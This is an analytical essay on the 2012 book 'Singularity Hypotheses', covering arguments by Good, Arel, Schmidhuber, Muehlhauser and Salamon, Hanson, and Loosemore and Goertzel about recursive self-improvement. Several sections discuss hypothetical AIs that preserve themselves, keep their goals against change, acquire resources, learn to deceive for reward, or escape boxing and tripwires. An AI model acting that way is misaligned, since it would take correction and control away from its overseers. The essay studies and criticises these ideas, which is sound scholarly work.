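# The arguments for an intelligence explosion in "Singularity Hypotheses" (2012)

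## The book, Good's idea, and the shorter cases by Arel and Schmidhuber

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines that can design better machines begin a series of improvements that takes them far beyond human intelligence. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In 2012 Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume of twenty chapters with arguments for and against it. Four of the chapters argue that machines will probably go far beyond the human level.

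Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, matches humans in virtually all domains of interest, unlike a chess program, which does one narrow task. A superintelligence greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, whether one system edits itself or several design their successors, so that each gain helps to produce the next. Some writers use "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion, while others use it for any abrupt break in history caused by technology.

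### Good's argument

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes every human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, though Good leaves this step to the reader. He concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humanity needs to make. He adds in the same sentence that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that later writers often leave out.

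The first half of Good's argument is hard to fault. If people managed to build the first such machine, a much better designer should manage to build a better one. But repeated improvement need not be an explosion. If each new machine adds half as much ability as the one before it added, improvement never stops, yet the total gain never exceeds twice the first. If each gain is at least as large as the last and takes no longer to achieve, ability keeps climbing until it reaches some physical limit. Good gives no reason to expect the second pattern over the first, and much of the later dispute is about which to expect.

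Good also starts from a machine that is already far more intelligent than any human. Most later versions start from human-level AI, which is easier to reach but makes it less certain that an explosion would follow.

### The book and its questions

The editors were Amnon H. Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, and the philosophers James H. Moor, Johnny H. Søraker and Eric Steinhart. They thought many speculative forecasts had given the subject a bad name. In *About the Volume*, a statement on the book's website, they asked for essays that would restate the singularity hypothesis as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture", meaning one clear enough for evidence to count against it.

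In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) put fifteen questions to the contributors, including what exactly is supposed to be accelerating and whether anyone can reliably extrapolate the rise of machine intelligence. The eighth question, which bears most directly on Good, is what the necessary and sufficient conditions are for an intelligence explosion, which the editors gloss as "a runaway effect", and how likely one actually is. An explosion can't happen unless every necessary condition is met, and one such condition is a machine that can do useful work on AI design. Sufficient conditions would together guarantee an explosion, but they are much harder to supply because they have to rule out cases like the shrinking gains above.

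Eden and colleagues also describe a separate case, the "Argument from Acceleration", whose best-known defender is the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. It holds that technological progress has long been speeding up, that there are good reasons to think it will go on doing so for several more decades, and that if it does, it will radically transform human bodies, minds, societies and economies. The argument concludes that such a transformation is likely, and Kurzweil puts it around 2045. Kurzweil extrapolates from a past trend, whereas Good describes a mechanism that doesn't depend on one. Good's reasoning would still hold if technology had advanced at a slow, constant pace for ten thousand years. Technology could also go on accelerating without any machine designing its successor.

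Part I of the book presents the case that machine superintelligence is probable, Part II covers the values and dangers of such machines, Part III covers humans who enhance themselves, and Part IV is sceptical. In Part IV, the futurist Theodore Modis argues that technologies follow S-shaped curves, which look exponential early on and then flatten. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti argue that the pace of change is already slowing. Both objections challenge the second step of the acceleration argument. They affect Good's argument only to the extent that a slowdown would delay or prevent the first machine able to start the process. A panel of the main American association for AI research addresses Good's claim more directly and is highly sceptical of it.

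The contents list on Steinhart's website, under the title *The Singularity Hypothesis*, shows at least one commentary on seventeen of the nineteen essays that follow the overview. Supporters and skeptics both wrote replies; Kurzweil answers Modis, and critics answer every chapter of Part I. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue for an intelligence explosion in general terms in one of those chapters, as do Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel in another. The other two chapters are by computer scientists who point to methods they already have.

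### Arel: a machine that is never satisfied

Itamar Arel, of the University of Tennessee, sketched his case in an abstract, *Reward-Driven Learning and the Threat of an Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence Singularity* (2011), and argued it in full in *The Threat of a Reward-Driven Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). He makes one claim about how to build AGI and another about what it will do to its builders.

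Arel splits an intelligent agent into perception and action. Perception has to turn a large amount of raw data into a usable summary of the situation. This is hard because of what the mathematician Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality, in which the difficulty of learning from data grows exponentially with the number of measurements. If each measurement has ten possible values, three measurements give a thousand cases and six give a million. Arel's solution is deep learning, which stacks many layers of simple units. The lowest layer finds regularities in the raw data, such as the pixels of an image, and each higher layer finds regularities in the output of the layer below it, so that the top layers hold a compact description of the situation.

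For action Arel turns to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things out, receives a numerical reward after each step, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time. In the usual form the agent maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₖ is the reward at step k and γ is a discount factor below 1. Arel objects that discounting makes the agent short-sighted. With γ at 0.9, a reward a hundred steps away counts for less than one thirty-thousandth of a reward now, while people plan over decades. So he proposes that the agent maximise the expected value of a different sum:

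(r₀ − ρ₀) + (r₁ − ρ₁) + (r₂ − ρ₂) + …

Here ρₖ is a running average of the rewards so far. The agent updates it at each step by the rule ρₖ = (1 − α)ρₖ₋₁ + αrₖ, with α between 0 and 1. Each term is a surprise, the amount by which the reward is above or below what the agent is used to.

Arel builds his warning on this formula, under the heading of "perpetual dissatisfaction". A rise in reward pleases the agent at first, but the surprise fades as the running average catches up, and the agent then needs still more reward to be pleased again. Arel calls the process unbounded and compares it to the way people get used to good fortune. He argues that such an agent, if given far greater powers than humans have, will conclude that humans too often stand in the way of its self-improvement, and that humans will see it as a threat and want to eliminate it. He considers precautions, including public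 education and hard limits on the machine's computing power and memory, but expects legal bans to work only partly, because some governments will ignore them.

The mathematics does not support this. Rearranging the update rule shows that each surprise, rₖ − ρₖ, equals (1 − α)/α times the change in the running average at that step. When the surprises are added up, the intermediate averages cancel, so the total depends only on where the average starts and ends. Suppose α = 0.1, the average starts at 0, and rewards cannot exceed 1. An agent that gets the maximum reward at every step accumulates 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which sums to 9, and no other behaviour can give it a higher total. The total is limited unless the rewards can grow forever. Even an agent with an unlimited appetite for reward comes into conflict with humans only if conflict brings it more reward than the alternatives,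 and that depends on circumstances that no reward formula specifies. There are better arguments for expecting conflict, including one that Muehlhauser and Salamon use, but they do not depend on dissatisfaction.

In his comment on Arel in Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012), William J. Rapaport objects to the word "inevitable" but doesn't dispute the equations. He points out that humans presumably try to maximise their wellbeing too, and that they sometimes endanger humanity but have also found ways to contain the danger. He asks why machines could not be given some of these. Rapaport thinks Arel has assumed without argument that an AGI must differ from humans in some crucial respect. He adds that anything with truly general intelligence would have to understand language and reason explicitly, so people could hope to negotiate with it.

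This is enough to refute the claim of inevitability, because humans seek rewards and mostly manage to live together. It is less reassuring about the danger, since law, reputation and bargaining restrain people partly because no one person is vastly stronger than the rest. Arel had already pointed out that dangerous humans have roughly the same physical and mental limits as everybody else, and that an AGI would not. A shared language makes a bargain possible but gives the stronger party no reason to keep it.

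Arel's route has held up well as engineering. The leading AI systems of late 2026 are deep neural networks, and their developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. However, he imagined an agent that learns from its own experience without a teacher, whereas developers first train these systems to predict huge amounts of human text. He also expected the necessary computing density to come from special analogue chips, but the field stayed with digital ones. Being right about how to build such a machine does not make him right about what it will do. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) start from much the same ingredients but argue more cautiously that, without substantial effort to prevent it, AGIs *could* learn to deceive people to get higher reward and come to pursue goals that conflict with human interests. They allow that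 such effort could succeed, which Arel rules out by calling the outcome "inevitable".

### Schmidhuber: optimal problem solvers and a converging history

Jürgen Schmidhuber directed research at IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, and his chapter is partly a report on the laboratory's work. Schmidhuber (2012) argues that AI has become a formal science because theorists now have problem solvers that are provably optimal and completely general. One of them, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, predicts the future by weighing every computable hypothesis about its environment, then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because the list of hypotheses is infinite. Another of Hutter's methods solves any well-defined problem as fast as the fastest provably correct program, apart from a small factor and a fixed delay, which may be astronomically long.

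Schmidhuber's own contribution, the Gödel machine, comes closest to Good's idea, which he says it makes precise. It is a program that contains a complete description of itself, its hardware and its goal. While it works, it also searches for proofs about its own future performance. When it finds a proof that changing its code would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search, it makes the change. The change may affect any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs. So self-improvement is at least a coherent idea with exact mathematics behind it. The machine may not improve much in practice, because it can use only the improvements it can prove, and proofs about complicated programs are hard to find. Schmidhuber acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had built a practical version.

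The practical progress Schmidhuber reports came from neural networks. Between 2009 and 2012 his laboratory's methods won seven international competitions, mostly in reading handwriting and recognising images. In a 2011 contest to recognise traffic signs, the laboratory's network got 0.56 per cent of the signs wrong, while humans averaged 1.16 per cent.

The other half of the case is about history. In an earlier version of the chapter, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber had already noticed that the great turning points seem to arrive at ever shorter intervals. He takes a human lifetime as 80 years, counts back from a date he calls Omega, which he sets at about 2040, and halves the distance each time:

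| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,000 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8000 BC | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3000 BC | First high civilisations, writing |
| 32 | 500 BC | Persian empire, Greek science and democracy |
| 16 | AD 760 | Book printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Renaissance, printing press in Europe |
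| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, start of the industrial revolution |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, mobile phones, the World Wide Web |

The next steps fall around 2020 and 2030, then in 2035, and so on, with infinitely many before 2040. Schmidhuber gets the same date from the history of computing. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer roughly two centuries after the first mechanical calculator (1623), the first working computers came a century after that, and the World Wide Web (1990) followed half a century later. Further gaps of 25 years, 12½ years and so on would add up to another 50 years, ending again in 2040.

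Schmidhuber then raises the best objection himself. He was born in 1963 and would like to see Omega, and he admits that he may be picking out patterns that suit him. He suggests that a historian in 1525 could have found a similar pattern in the printing press (around 1444), Columbus's arrival in America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and would have predicted the end of history for about 1540. Perhaps people and history books give equal space to the last lifetime, the two before it, the four before those, and so on. If so, anyone looking at history, in any century, will think it is about to converge.

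That explanation is more convincing than the pattern. Schmidhuber allows each date an error of about ten per cent, or some four thousand years for the earliest, and with margins that wide it would be hard not to find an important event near each date. The editors had hoped to replace claims of this kind with ones that evidence could refute.

Schmidhuber's commentators were harsher. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman doubted that the competition results had much to do with intelligence. In reading handwriting, he wrote, the only standard of correctness is what human labellers say, so a network that does well has only learned to agree with them. Sloman would have been impressed by a robot that could build a toy crane from a picture, or by a machine that did mathematics, science or music as well as an outstanding student. In Schmidhuber's formal problem, an agent receives a list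 of numbers at each tick of a clock and sends another back. Sloman thought this left out what makes building a crane difficult, which is that the structure and the relations that matter keep changing during the work.

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello objected to each inference. They argued that faster computers do not produce the right programs, and that the attempt to have machines write programs was "wholly and embarrassingly stalled". They also argued that recognising characters has nothing to do with using language, and that the milestones were chosen to fit. They promised to take notice once a machine could debate them "extemporaneously and non-idiotically in real time".

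The Bringsjords and Bello are still right that nobody can deduce Omega from Moore's law, a few prizes and a list of dates, but their judgement of the technology has not held up. AI systems now write working programs from ordinary descriptions, argue competently in real time, and far surpass Sloman's outstanding student in mathematics. These systems descend from the neural networks that the Bringsjords and Bello dismissed. The systems use neither a Gödel machine nor the approach behind Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, which the Bringsjords and Bello called the greatest AI achievement of the new millennium.

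The 2040 date for machines that outdo humans seems much less far-fetched in 2026 than it did in 2012, but because of progress in neural networks, not because of the historical pattern. The pattern has faced one real test since 2012, the turning point due around 2020. Schmidhuber had not said what it would be, only that some computers would by then match a human brain in raw computing power. Either large language models, which arrived at about the right time, or the pandemic could therefore be counted as the turning point.

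## Muehlhauser and Salamon's three claims, and Hanson's commentary

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Arel and Schmidhuber argue from particular methods of building AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, try to do without any, and defend three claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
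2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything humans value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

Muehlhauser and Salamon define intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", the ability to bring about preferred outcomes in many kinds of situation, relative to the resources used. If two agents are equally good at getting what they want, the one that needs less time and computing power is more intelligent. A machine can meet this definition without being conscious or thinking like a person. They concede in a footnote that, oddly, extra hardware makes a machine more powerful but not more intelligent under this definition.

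Muehlhauser and Salamon do not assume that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) will continue, that faster hardware means faster thought, or that progress in AI will speed up. They also avoid telling a detailed story about the future, because a story with ten steps, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before, has only a 35 per cent chance of coming true. Instead, they look for outcomes that many different paths lead to, just as many evolutionary paths led to eyes. Most criticisms of Kurzweil's curves therefore do not apply to their argument.

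### Human-level AI before 2100

Muehlhauser and Salamon go through the usual ways of forecasting AI, from polling experts to extrapolating computer speeds, and trust none of them. The most precise method is a toy model in a footnote. In it, a weighted coin has been tossed every year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which launched AI as a field, and AI arrives the first time the coin comes up "AI". Nobody knows the weighting, but by 2012 there had been 56 tosses and no AI.

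If the yearly chance is p, the chance of 56 blank years is (1 − p)⁵⁶. This is 0.3 per cent for a yearly chance of 10 per cent and about 57 per cent for a yearly chance of 1 per cent, so the blank years favour the lower chance by about 200 to 1. But they barely help to distinguish a yearly chance of 1 in 200 from a yearly chance of 1 in two million.

Forecasting with the model also requires a starting assumption about the coin. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule starts by treating every possible yearly chance as equally likely. After n years without AI, the chance of m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With 56 years past and 88 left until 2100, that chance is 57/145, or 39 per cent, so the chance of AI by 2100 is about 61 per cent. Muehlhauser and Salamon mention Laplace's rule but do not do this calculation.

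Muehlhauser and Salamon were right to treat the model only as a starting point. As they say, the result depends on when the coin tossing began. Counting from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence gives 58 per cent, but counting from the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in 2008, gives 95 per cent. The model also uses the same chance every year, however many people work on the problem. They compare AI research to a man digging a ten-kilometre ditch at 100 metres a day. He would probably need 100 days if he kept working alone, but then twenty more people arrive with mechanical diggers.

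Muehlhauser and Salamon ultimately rely on judgement. It seems wrong to them to be 90 per cent sure that AI will arrive this century, given the field's history of failed predictions, or to be 90 per cent sure that it won't. They admit that this is not a scientific result.

Fourteen years later, the claim looks too cautious, if anything. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that specialists disputed the announcement.

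Muehlhauser and Salamon defined human-level AI as matching humans in virtually all domains. They said that IBM's quiz-playing Watson would be helpless if someone dropped it in a pond or asked it to do original science. OpenAI's Astra copes far better with unfamiliar situations. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into strange game-like environments without instructions, it scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up, according to AGI Society, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. But on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software, it scored 72.6 per cent, according to OpenAI's release page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra doesn't yet match humans in virtually all domains, but Muehlhauser and Salamon's claim covers the period up to 2100, which is 74 years away.

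Muehlhauser and Salamon expected AI to advance by a different route from the one it took. Like Schmidhuber, they cited AIXI and the Gödel machine as breakthroughs, and they thought whole brain emulation, a computer model of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its thinking, might be the more predictable path. Their list of things that might speed up progress has proved more accurate. It included more hardware, commercial demand and very large datasets, which had already improved speech recognition and translation more than cleverer hand-written programs had.

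### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Muehlhauser and Salamon begin the second claim by arguing that humans are probably far below the highest possible intelligence, since they are just the first species clever enough to build a civilisation. A machine would also have several advantages over a brain. The skull and the body's energy supply limit a brain to 85–100 billion neurons, while a machine could be the size of a warehouse. Nerve signals travel at 75 metres a second at most, and neurons fire too slowly for a brain to quickly do anything that takes more than about a hundred sequential steps. Software can move to faster hardware when it becomes available.

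The evidence that size matters for intelligence is weak. Muehlhauser and Salamon note that human brains are about 3.5 times as large as chimpanzees' and that brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.35, but that correlation means size accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in IQ. They add that programs would need changes to make good use of a much larger machine.

The argument from copying is stronger. It takes decades to educate a scientist, and the next one has to start again. If one AI becomes 10 per cent better at earning money than the others, its owners can copy it onto all the others' machines. Engineers could also edit an AI and test the result much more precisely than anyone can alter a brain. Copies with the same goals could work together with fewer of the conflicts that hold back human organisations. They could also use higher earnings to rent hardware for more copies,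 as long as the work can be divided, whereas a person whose salary rises a hundredfold can't work a hundred times as many hours.

Together these advantages make it likely that the first human-level AI would soon become a very large and fast research workforce. They are weaker evidence of how much that workforce would achieve, especially because copies of one researcher are likely to share its blind spots.

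Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that AIs would use these advantages to improve themselves because self-improvement is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with almost any final goal. They take the idea of such goals from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Whether an AI's final goal is to cure malaria or to make paperclips, it is more likely to succeed if it continues to exist, becomes more intelligent and acquires more resources. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, because a future version with a different goal would stop pursuing the present one.

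This argument shows what would be useful to an AI, which may differ from what the AI will do. For example, an AI that only wants to answer one question by noon has little reason to acquire a power station. The goals of self-improvement and preserving current goals can also conflict, because an AI that redesigns itself risks changing what it wants. Muehlhauser and Salamon list keeping goals stable under radical self-modification among the unsolved problems of AI safety. A careful AI might refuse to improve itself until it had solved that problem.

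The explosion doesn't depend on the AI's motives, though, because companies and governments want better AI regardless. The feedback loop only requires machines that are better than people at designing AI.

A footnote, which draws on work by the economist Robin Hanson, deals with what happens before machines can do the whole job. Suppose AI does a share f of the work instantly while people do the rest as slowly as before. A project that took a year now takes 1 − f years, so the speed-up is 1/(1 − f). Since no AI is really instant, this is a ceiling:

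| Share of the work automated | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 51% | 2.04 times |
| 98% | 50 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit from human slowness |

Going from 50 to 51 per cent barely raises the ceiling, while going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles it. AI could therefore take over most of AI research with modest effects, and the last few steps could then make an enormous difference.

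The same formula is also a reason for doubt. Some of the time in AI research is spent waiting for experiments to run or chips to arrive, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait. If waiting takes up 5 per cent of the time, progress can't become more than 20 times as fast, however clever the machines are.

The weakest step in the chapter is from machines that can improve AI to what Muehlhauser and Salamon call a "rapid cascade" of improvements. Suppose each round of improvement doubles what the designers can do in a year, and the first round takes one year. If every round needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, each takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and any number of rounds would fit into four years, barring physical limits. But if every round needs three times as much work, each takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, so the improvements come more and more slowly.

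Muehlhauser and Salamon list the "depletion of low-hanging fruit", which makes discoveries harder, among the things that might delay human-level AI. But they do not return to it when they discuss machines taking over the research, where it matters most. They also promised not to assume that progress in AI will accelerate, and a rapid cascade is an acceleration. So they have good reasons to expect a burst of progress when human-level AI arrives, but not to expect each gain to lead to another at least as fast.

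They also decline to discuss how fast the explosion would be, or whether it would be local or global. This is awkward, because they define it as a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" beyond human abilities. Salamon and Bostrom had been bolder in *The Intelligence Explosion*, a January 2011 abstract for the same book, judging that comparatively few scenarios lacked a fairly rapid takeoff. They pointed out that the pace of growth has changed before. In early prehistory, the human economy took about a million years to grow enough to feed another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC it took two centuries, and the modern economy does it in ninety minutes. They admitted that this doesn't show that AI would cause another such change, only that the current pace may not continue.

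### Why they expect harm by default

Muehlhauser and Salamon think that advanced AI would by default lead to human extinction. They argue that high intelligence can serve any goal, and that becoming smarter will not give an AI kinder goals, because it has a reason to keep the ones it has. It will also seek resources, including the land and materials that people depend on. If its goals do not include what humans value, it may destroy those things as a side effect, without any hostility toward people. By then humans could no more bargain with it than chimpanzees can bargain with humans.

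Nobody knows how to write down good goals for an AI. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), another chapter in the same book, argues that human values are complex and hard to specify. Muehlhauser and Salamon doubt that teaching an AI by reward and punishment would be any easier. They want a Friendly AI, whose utility function is stable and good for humans. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the AI prefers. They worry that brain emulations and programs produced by artificial evolution may have no clear "slot" for a utility function. Even if a transparent design had a slot, someone would still have to decide what to put in it.

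Muehlhauser and Salamon have little faith in the alternatives to Friendly AI. Locking up a superintelligence, or fitting it with tripwires that shut it down, would require humans to outwit something cleverer than themselves. An AI that only answers questions would be safer, but another team might soon build one that acts. Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote another chapter of the book, has suggested a global "Nanny AI" to delay the singularity while people decide what they want from it. Muehlhauser and Salamon suspect that building a trustworthy one would mean solving nearly all the problems of Friendly AI first.

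Muehlhauser and Salamon recommend "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritizing work that reduces risk over work that increases it, so that people learn how to make superhuman AI safe before they learn how to make it at all. If that succeeds, they expect superintelligence to help with problems as different as cancer and economic instability. Their advice is good in principle but hard to follow, because much research both reduces and increases risk. For example, a method that makes a model better at following instructions makes it safer but also more useful, which attracts funding for more capable models.

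AI developers have since built the kind of system that worried Muehlhauser and Salamon. OpenAI shapes GPT-6 Astra's behaviour through training, rather than by writing a utility function into it, and then tests the result. The company calls Astra its model most in line with human intent so far, and reports marked progress in how well it understands what users want and restrains its own behaviour. To test this, OpenAI built a new evaluation modelled on what it calls the "Hugging Face incident", after the site where developers share AI models. Engineers need to learn from such incidents partly because they cannot read a model's goals in its code.

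Specifying human values turned out to be easier in one respect than Muehlhauser and Salamon feared, since a model can learn a great deal about them without anyone listing them. But a system can understand people's values without adopting them as its goals, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a machine far more capable than its testers. No one has seen whether a trained model's goals would survive a long series of redesigns. The prediction that human extinction is the default outcome is still untested.

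### Hanson's commentary

Hanson, who wrote the printed commentary on the chapter, thinks Muehlhauser and Salamon have mistaken an old problem for a new one. He starts from three long trends: human capacities have grown; their growth has sped up, with big jumps from primates to humans, from humans to farmers and from farming to industry; and values have changed too, faster when capacities grew faster. Since people live at least as long as they used to, each person now sees more change in a lifetime and spends more years alongside younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike.

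On Hanson's view, it hardly matters whether the next generation consists of machines or of "biological meat". He quotes Muehlhauser and Salamon's warning about superior machines, replacing "machines" and "AI" with "descendants". He says that parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success, but that Muehlhauser and Salamon insist on a guarantee.

Hanson calls Muehlhauser and Salamon's remedy "value totalitarianism". Political totalitarians control society in detail to prevent unwanted political change, and will give up economic growth to do it. Value totalitarians would likewise control everything that affects values, and hold back the growth of human capacities until that control was complete. Hanson doubts this could work, because AI with a transparent design would have to come early and be efficient, and either every team would have to agree on good values or the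 first to succeed would have to have good values and stop all the others. He also dislikes the concentration of power this would take, and compares it to bringing up children who can't question what they have learned. He still concedes that the idea is among the responses worth considering.

"Totalitarianism" is a loaded word for a proposal that safety research should stay ahead, which people could achieve by speeding it up. But Hanson's concern about power has a basis in the text. Muehlhauser and Salamon write that a Friendly AI with enough of a lead "could permanently prevent the creation of unsafe AIs", and they do not say who would decide what counts as unsafe.

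Muehlhauser and Salamon had already answered the comparison between generations in a footnote, because Hanson had made it earlier in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. They argued that earlier conflicts threatened particular peoples, whereas this one could wipe out the human species. The stakes do differ, but this doesn't quite answer the objection. Every generation dies and leaves the world to its successors, so Hanson can ask why it matters that the successors are not human. The answer has to be that they might care about nothing that humans have ever valued.

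A forum post that reprints the commentary, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, comes closer to this. Replying on Muehlhauser and Salamon's behalf, the poster notes that one could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus a "descendant", and nobody would conclude that it deserves to be treated like a child, so anyone who makes the comparison has to show that AI resembles children in the ways that matter. The poster also rejects the charge of brainwashing, because whoever builds an AI determines its values, and choosing an unfriendly design shapes them just as much as choosing a friendly one.

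One reader adds that human generations have disagreed about gods and enemies, but not about whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computer hardware. Another thinks Hanson misread the chapter, and that Muehlhauser and Salamon were not worried about literal emulations of human brains. Hanson was right on that point, since the printed chapter lists whole brain emulations first among the designs that may lack a slot for goals.

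The poster makes the stronger argument about what an AI might be like, though Hanson's comparison fits trained models better than it fitted the hand-written programs of 2012. Trained models learn from human writing and then from correction, so they have something in common with children. But people can tolerate only modest success in passing on their values to children because no child grows up to be stronger than everyone else combined, as an AI might.

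Hanson does not dispute in his commentary that an intelligence explosion is likely. In his earlier reply to Chalmers, he says that a simple continuation of historical trends should eventually produce one. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later summary in which he expects that, if past trends continue, the world economy will go through a transition in the next few centuries and may then double every few months instead of every fifteen years.

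In other writings, Hanson disputes that the explosion would be sudden and local. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprints a summary of the case. In the scenario Hanson rejects, one small team finds a powerful new design for AI and keeps it secret, and within days or months its system outgrows the rest of the world economy. Hanson replies with fifteen short points. He argues, for example, that sixty years of research had shown that the overall design of an AI system matters only modestly, and that most progress does not come from a few geniuses. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that the sources behind these points were often weaker than the points.

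Hanson's objection weakens Muehlhauser and Salamon's remedy more than it weakens their forecast, because superintelligence could arrive even if he is right. Without one team far in the lead, no Friendly AI would be able to stop the other AIs, and safety would depend on what every team built.

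## Loosemore and Goertzel's answers to seven objections, and Bishop's commentary

Muehlhauser and Salamon expected a rapid cascade of improvements but said little about what might slow it down. The futurist Anders Sandberg had raised that question on 19 January 2011, on an email list for technology enthusiasts. At a recent workshop, some people had expected self-improving AI to advance too fast for the rest of society to keep up, leaving a single winner, while others had expected progress slow enough for several superintelligences to emerge. Sandberg listed seven factors that might determine the speed: economic growth, available investment, experimental data collection, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays.

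Richard Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, and Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Novamente, replied two months later in the article *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore 2011). The article treats growth and investment as one objection and adds another, that intelligence may need quantum computing. Loosemore and Goertzel's chapter has the same title and most of the same text, but it omits the quantum objection and replaces the word "refutation" with "counterargument".

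### The claim

Loosemore and Goertzel argue that an intelligence explosion is very likely once there is a self-understanding, human-level AGI, meaning one that can understand and improve its own design as well as the best human researchers could. A machine with only the intelligence to run a household would not be enough, because progress would still depend on how fast and how deeply humans think. They leave aside whether anyone can build a self-understanding AGI.

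Loosemore and Goertzel write 1H for human-level intelligence, and their claim covers a rise to 100H or 1,000H. They admit that nobody has a precise measure of intelligence that extends beyond humans. In the printed chapter, they borrow Chalmers's reply that the argument needs only some quantity that correlates with practical ability and can be increased by greater ability.

Going from 1H to 1,000H takes about ten doublings. Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that the first could take two months if the AGI ran on ordinary computers, or five years if it needed a rare supercomputer whose owners moved slowly. If all ten took as long as the first, the whole increase would take 20 months or 50 years. They would count even a century-long increase as an explosion of sorts, because machines that create more intelligent machines would be new. In their overview of the book, Eden and colleagues cite Loosemore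 and Goertzel's chapter for a "hard takeoff" of a few hours, but the chapter contains no such estimate.

Ten doublings in a century is one every ten years. Computer hardware had been improving much faster than that for decades without AGI, so the slowest version of the claim hardly depends on machines that improve themselves.

Loosemore and Goertzel say an AI could become more intelligent by running faster or by thinking in a better way, which they call greater "depth of thought". They expect depth to be harder to increase and perhaps subject to unknown limits, whereas engineers have long been speeding up hardware. They still count greater speed as greater intelligence, because a human mind running a thousand times faster would achieve more.

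But Loosemore and Goertzel also say an intelligence explosion could produce AIs as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. Most of their answers to the objections support only an increase in speed, and a mouse that thought a thousand times faster still couldn't learn algebra. Extra speed might likewise produce a thousand times as much research without producing a mind that can grasp things no human can.

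### Four answers that rely on faster hardware

An AGI might find its own software too complicated to improve. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that it could leave the software alone and develop faster hardware. They also expect the AGI to be a better programmer than any human, partly because it could connect directly to programming tools, but they say their case doesn't depend on this.

A shortage of hardware would matter because Loosemore and Goertzel's argument, like Muehlhauser and Salamon's, relies heavily on copying expert AIs. If each copy needs a supercomputer, people might build hundreds within a couple of years but not a million. Loosemore and Goertzel think this would slow only the start of the explosion, because hardware gets cheaper and the first copies would help design the next machines.

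Loosemore and Goertzel see little danger that AGIs would delay one another by waiting to communicate, since research divides into many separate tasks. They see bandwidth inside a single AGI as more of a problem. If every item in its working memory had to connect to every other, doubling the items would roughly quadruple the connections. That might limit depth of thought, but they argue that speed could rise several orders of magnitude first.

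They answer the objection about the speed of light in the same way. Neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond, and electronics could exchange them at least a thousand times faster. The arithmetic supports them, since light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, far enough to cross a very large computer.

However, they measure this room for improvement from the brain's speed, while the first AGI will probably run on chips. If it needs the full speed of those chips to think as well as a human, it will already have used up electronics' speed advantage over neurons. A thousandfold speed-up would then require much better chips or much better software.

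A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* doubts that chips would keep improving. Chip design involves problems such as finding the shortest route through many points, for which computer scientists know no method that is always fast. If the method is to try every combination, a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more yes-or-no choices in the same time. Each generation of hardware might therefore help less in designing the next. The objection is weaker because engineers can usually make do with a good design instead of the best one. The commenter had already become less sure of it.

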